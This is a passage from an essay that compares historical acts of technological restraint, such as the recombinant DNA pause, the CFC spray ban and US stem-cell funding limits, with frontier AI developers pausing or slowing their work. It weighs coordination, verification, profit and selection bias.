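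The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the opposite view, that the policy increased stem-cell funding by prompting states, companies and donors to act. Both views could be right, since new donors may have arrived only after the early decline. But state money can't explain the start of the recovery, because no state awarded grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. Furman and colleagues also caution that the decline may have been partly due to uncertainty after the 2000 election. When they compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on other stem cells, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that comparison less, because researchers could move from one field to the other.

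Their method compares the United States with other countries, so it can't show whether the field as a whole slowed down. It also can't detect new approaches. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic ones, and a year later his laboratory and one in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Yamanaka did this partly to avoid using embryos. If the American restrictions encouraged such work, they may have sped up the most useful part of the field.

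### Five features that might explain the results

The cases differ in how many actors could do the work, how much those actors gained by continuing, and how easily others could check that they had stopped. They also differ in whether a safer alternative met the same need and whether the first actor to stop asked for a rule that applied to everyone.

| Case | Capable actors | Gain from continuing | Ease of checking | Safer alternative | Sought a general rule |
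|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Two groups at first | Credit, then military advantage | Easy for papers, hard for research | None | Yes |
| Rotblat | One leading project | Victory | Hard | None | Only later |
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Modest in 1974 | Fairly easy | Other experiments | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Several countries | Small for nuclear powers | Very hard | Not needed by nuclear powers | Yes |
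| CFC sprays | A few dozen producers | Moderate | Fairly easy | Pumps and other propellants | Yes |
| Stem-cell funding | Several countries | Large for science and medicine | Easy | Adult cells, partly | No |
| Frontier AI | Three leaders, several followers | Enormous | Mixed | Weaker models, partly | Yes |

Six cases can't separate the effects of five features, but a few comparisons are informative. Having few actors and asking for a general rule weren't enough for Szilard, whose first attempt failed because one of only two groups refused. In the three cases that led to widely shared rules (recombinant DNA, biological weapons and CFCs), the first to stop gave up little and asked others to do the same.

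Frontier AI has only three leading developers, which should make restraint easier to coordinate, but a joint pause would probably also need Chinese developers to agree.

The comparison between AI and Paul Berg's 1974 letter, which asked biologists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, is weakest on profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue running above $100 billion a year, whereas the biologists of 1974 mostly worked at universities, and Genentech didn't exist yet. If Berg had written his letter five years later, some of the recipients would have had shareholders to answer to.

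An agreement on AI would be easier to check than one on biological weapons was, because a government could develop those weapons in an ordinary-looking laboratory, while a frontier training site needs a huge number of chips and enough electricity for a small city. But outsiders can't tell what the chips are doing, so an agreement to stop building data centres would be much easier to check today than an agreement to stop training.

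Whether a safer alternative is good enough depends on the customer. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can use last year's model, just as someone who wanted deodorant could buy a pump spray. That may be one reason Anthropic could delay pretraining without losing many customers. A government that wants the strongest hacking tool, or a company that wants AI to do its research, can't get the same result from a weaker model.

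Anthropic has pressed for general rules, and other companies had already copied its safety policy. In this respect, its pretraining delay resembles the ban on CFC sprays more than the limits on stem-cell funding. But Nixon and the CFC regulators had government backing, while Anthropic is asking for legislation from a government whose president has called the danger a hoax. Its attempts to involve competitors have also led to an antitrust suit.

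The comparison between CFCs and AI is weakest on time. The world took 13 years to get from Molina and Rowland's warning to the Montreal Protocol, and production had almost recovered in the meantime. An AI company that stops may have only weeks or months before a competitor overtakes it. A rival that carries on can also use its AI to develop better AI, an advantage that earlier technologies didn't offer. Regulators could ban CFCs in spray cans while still allowing them in refrigerators, but harmful and harmless uses of AI are harder to separate because the same model can write a spreadsheet formula and break into a computer.

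### Are these cases famous because they worked?

People remember acts of restraint that left a trace, so the well-known cases can give a misleading success rate. Suppose 100 people or organisations tried to hold back a technology and ten succeeded. If historians wrote about nine of the ten successes and nine of the 90 failures, half of the well-known cases would be successes, even though only one attempt in ten worked. We know about Rotblat's departure largely because of what he did afterwards, and other researchers may have turned down weapons work without anyone recording it.

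Restraint can also go unrecorded because it succeeded. A scientist who abandons a dangerous idea doesn't publish a paper about it, and nobody writes the history of an industry that never developed.

Grace starts instead with valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic editing of human embryos. She finds embryo editing particularly striking because hardly any country pursues it, even though it might make a country more competitive and no international agreement explains the restraint. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, China sent him to prison.

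Grace's list is good evidence against the idea that people will build anything useful that they know how to build. It is weaker evidence of what single acts can achieve, since many of these technologies faced laws, ethical objections and public opposition in several countries at once. Some may also have been less valuable than they looked. Grace wonders whether countries gave up certain weapons because the weapons weren't much use.

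One of her examples does involve a single country. From 1979 to 2006, a US Food and Drug Administration rule effectively stopped work on vaccines against group A streptococcus, after an early trial raised fears that such a vaccine could cause rheumatic fever. The bacterium was killing about half a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, yet no other country approved a vaccine in that time. So others may not take over the work, even when the need is enormous, if the people who need the product have little money. Frontier AI developers have plenty of paying customers, so this is a poor precedent for an AI company that stops alone.

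Grace's list also has a selection problem, because it leaves out technologies that people built despite efforts to stop them. For a fair test, researchers could take every technology that scientists publicly called dangerous between, say, 1950 and 2000, and record the five features as they stood at the time of the warning. They would then compare the technologies that one actor gave up first with similar ones that nobody gave up. The six cases would be part of a real pattern if wider limits followed much more often, or dangerous capabilities arrived much later, when one actor had stopped first. Finding no difference would suggest that the cases are mostly anecdotes.
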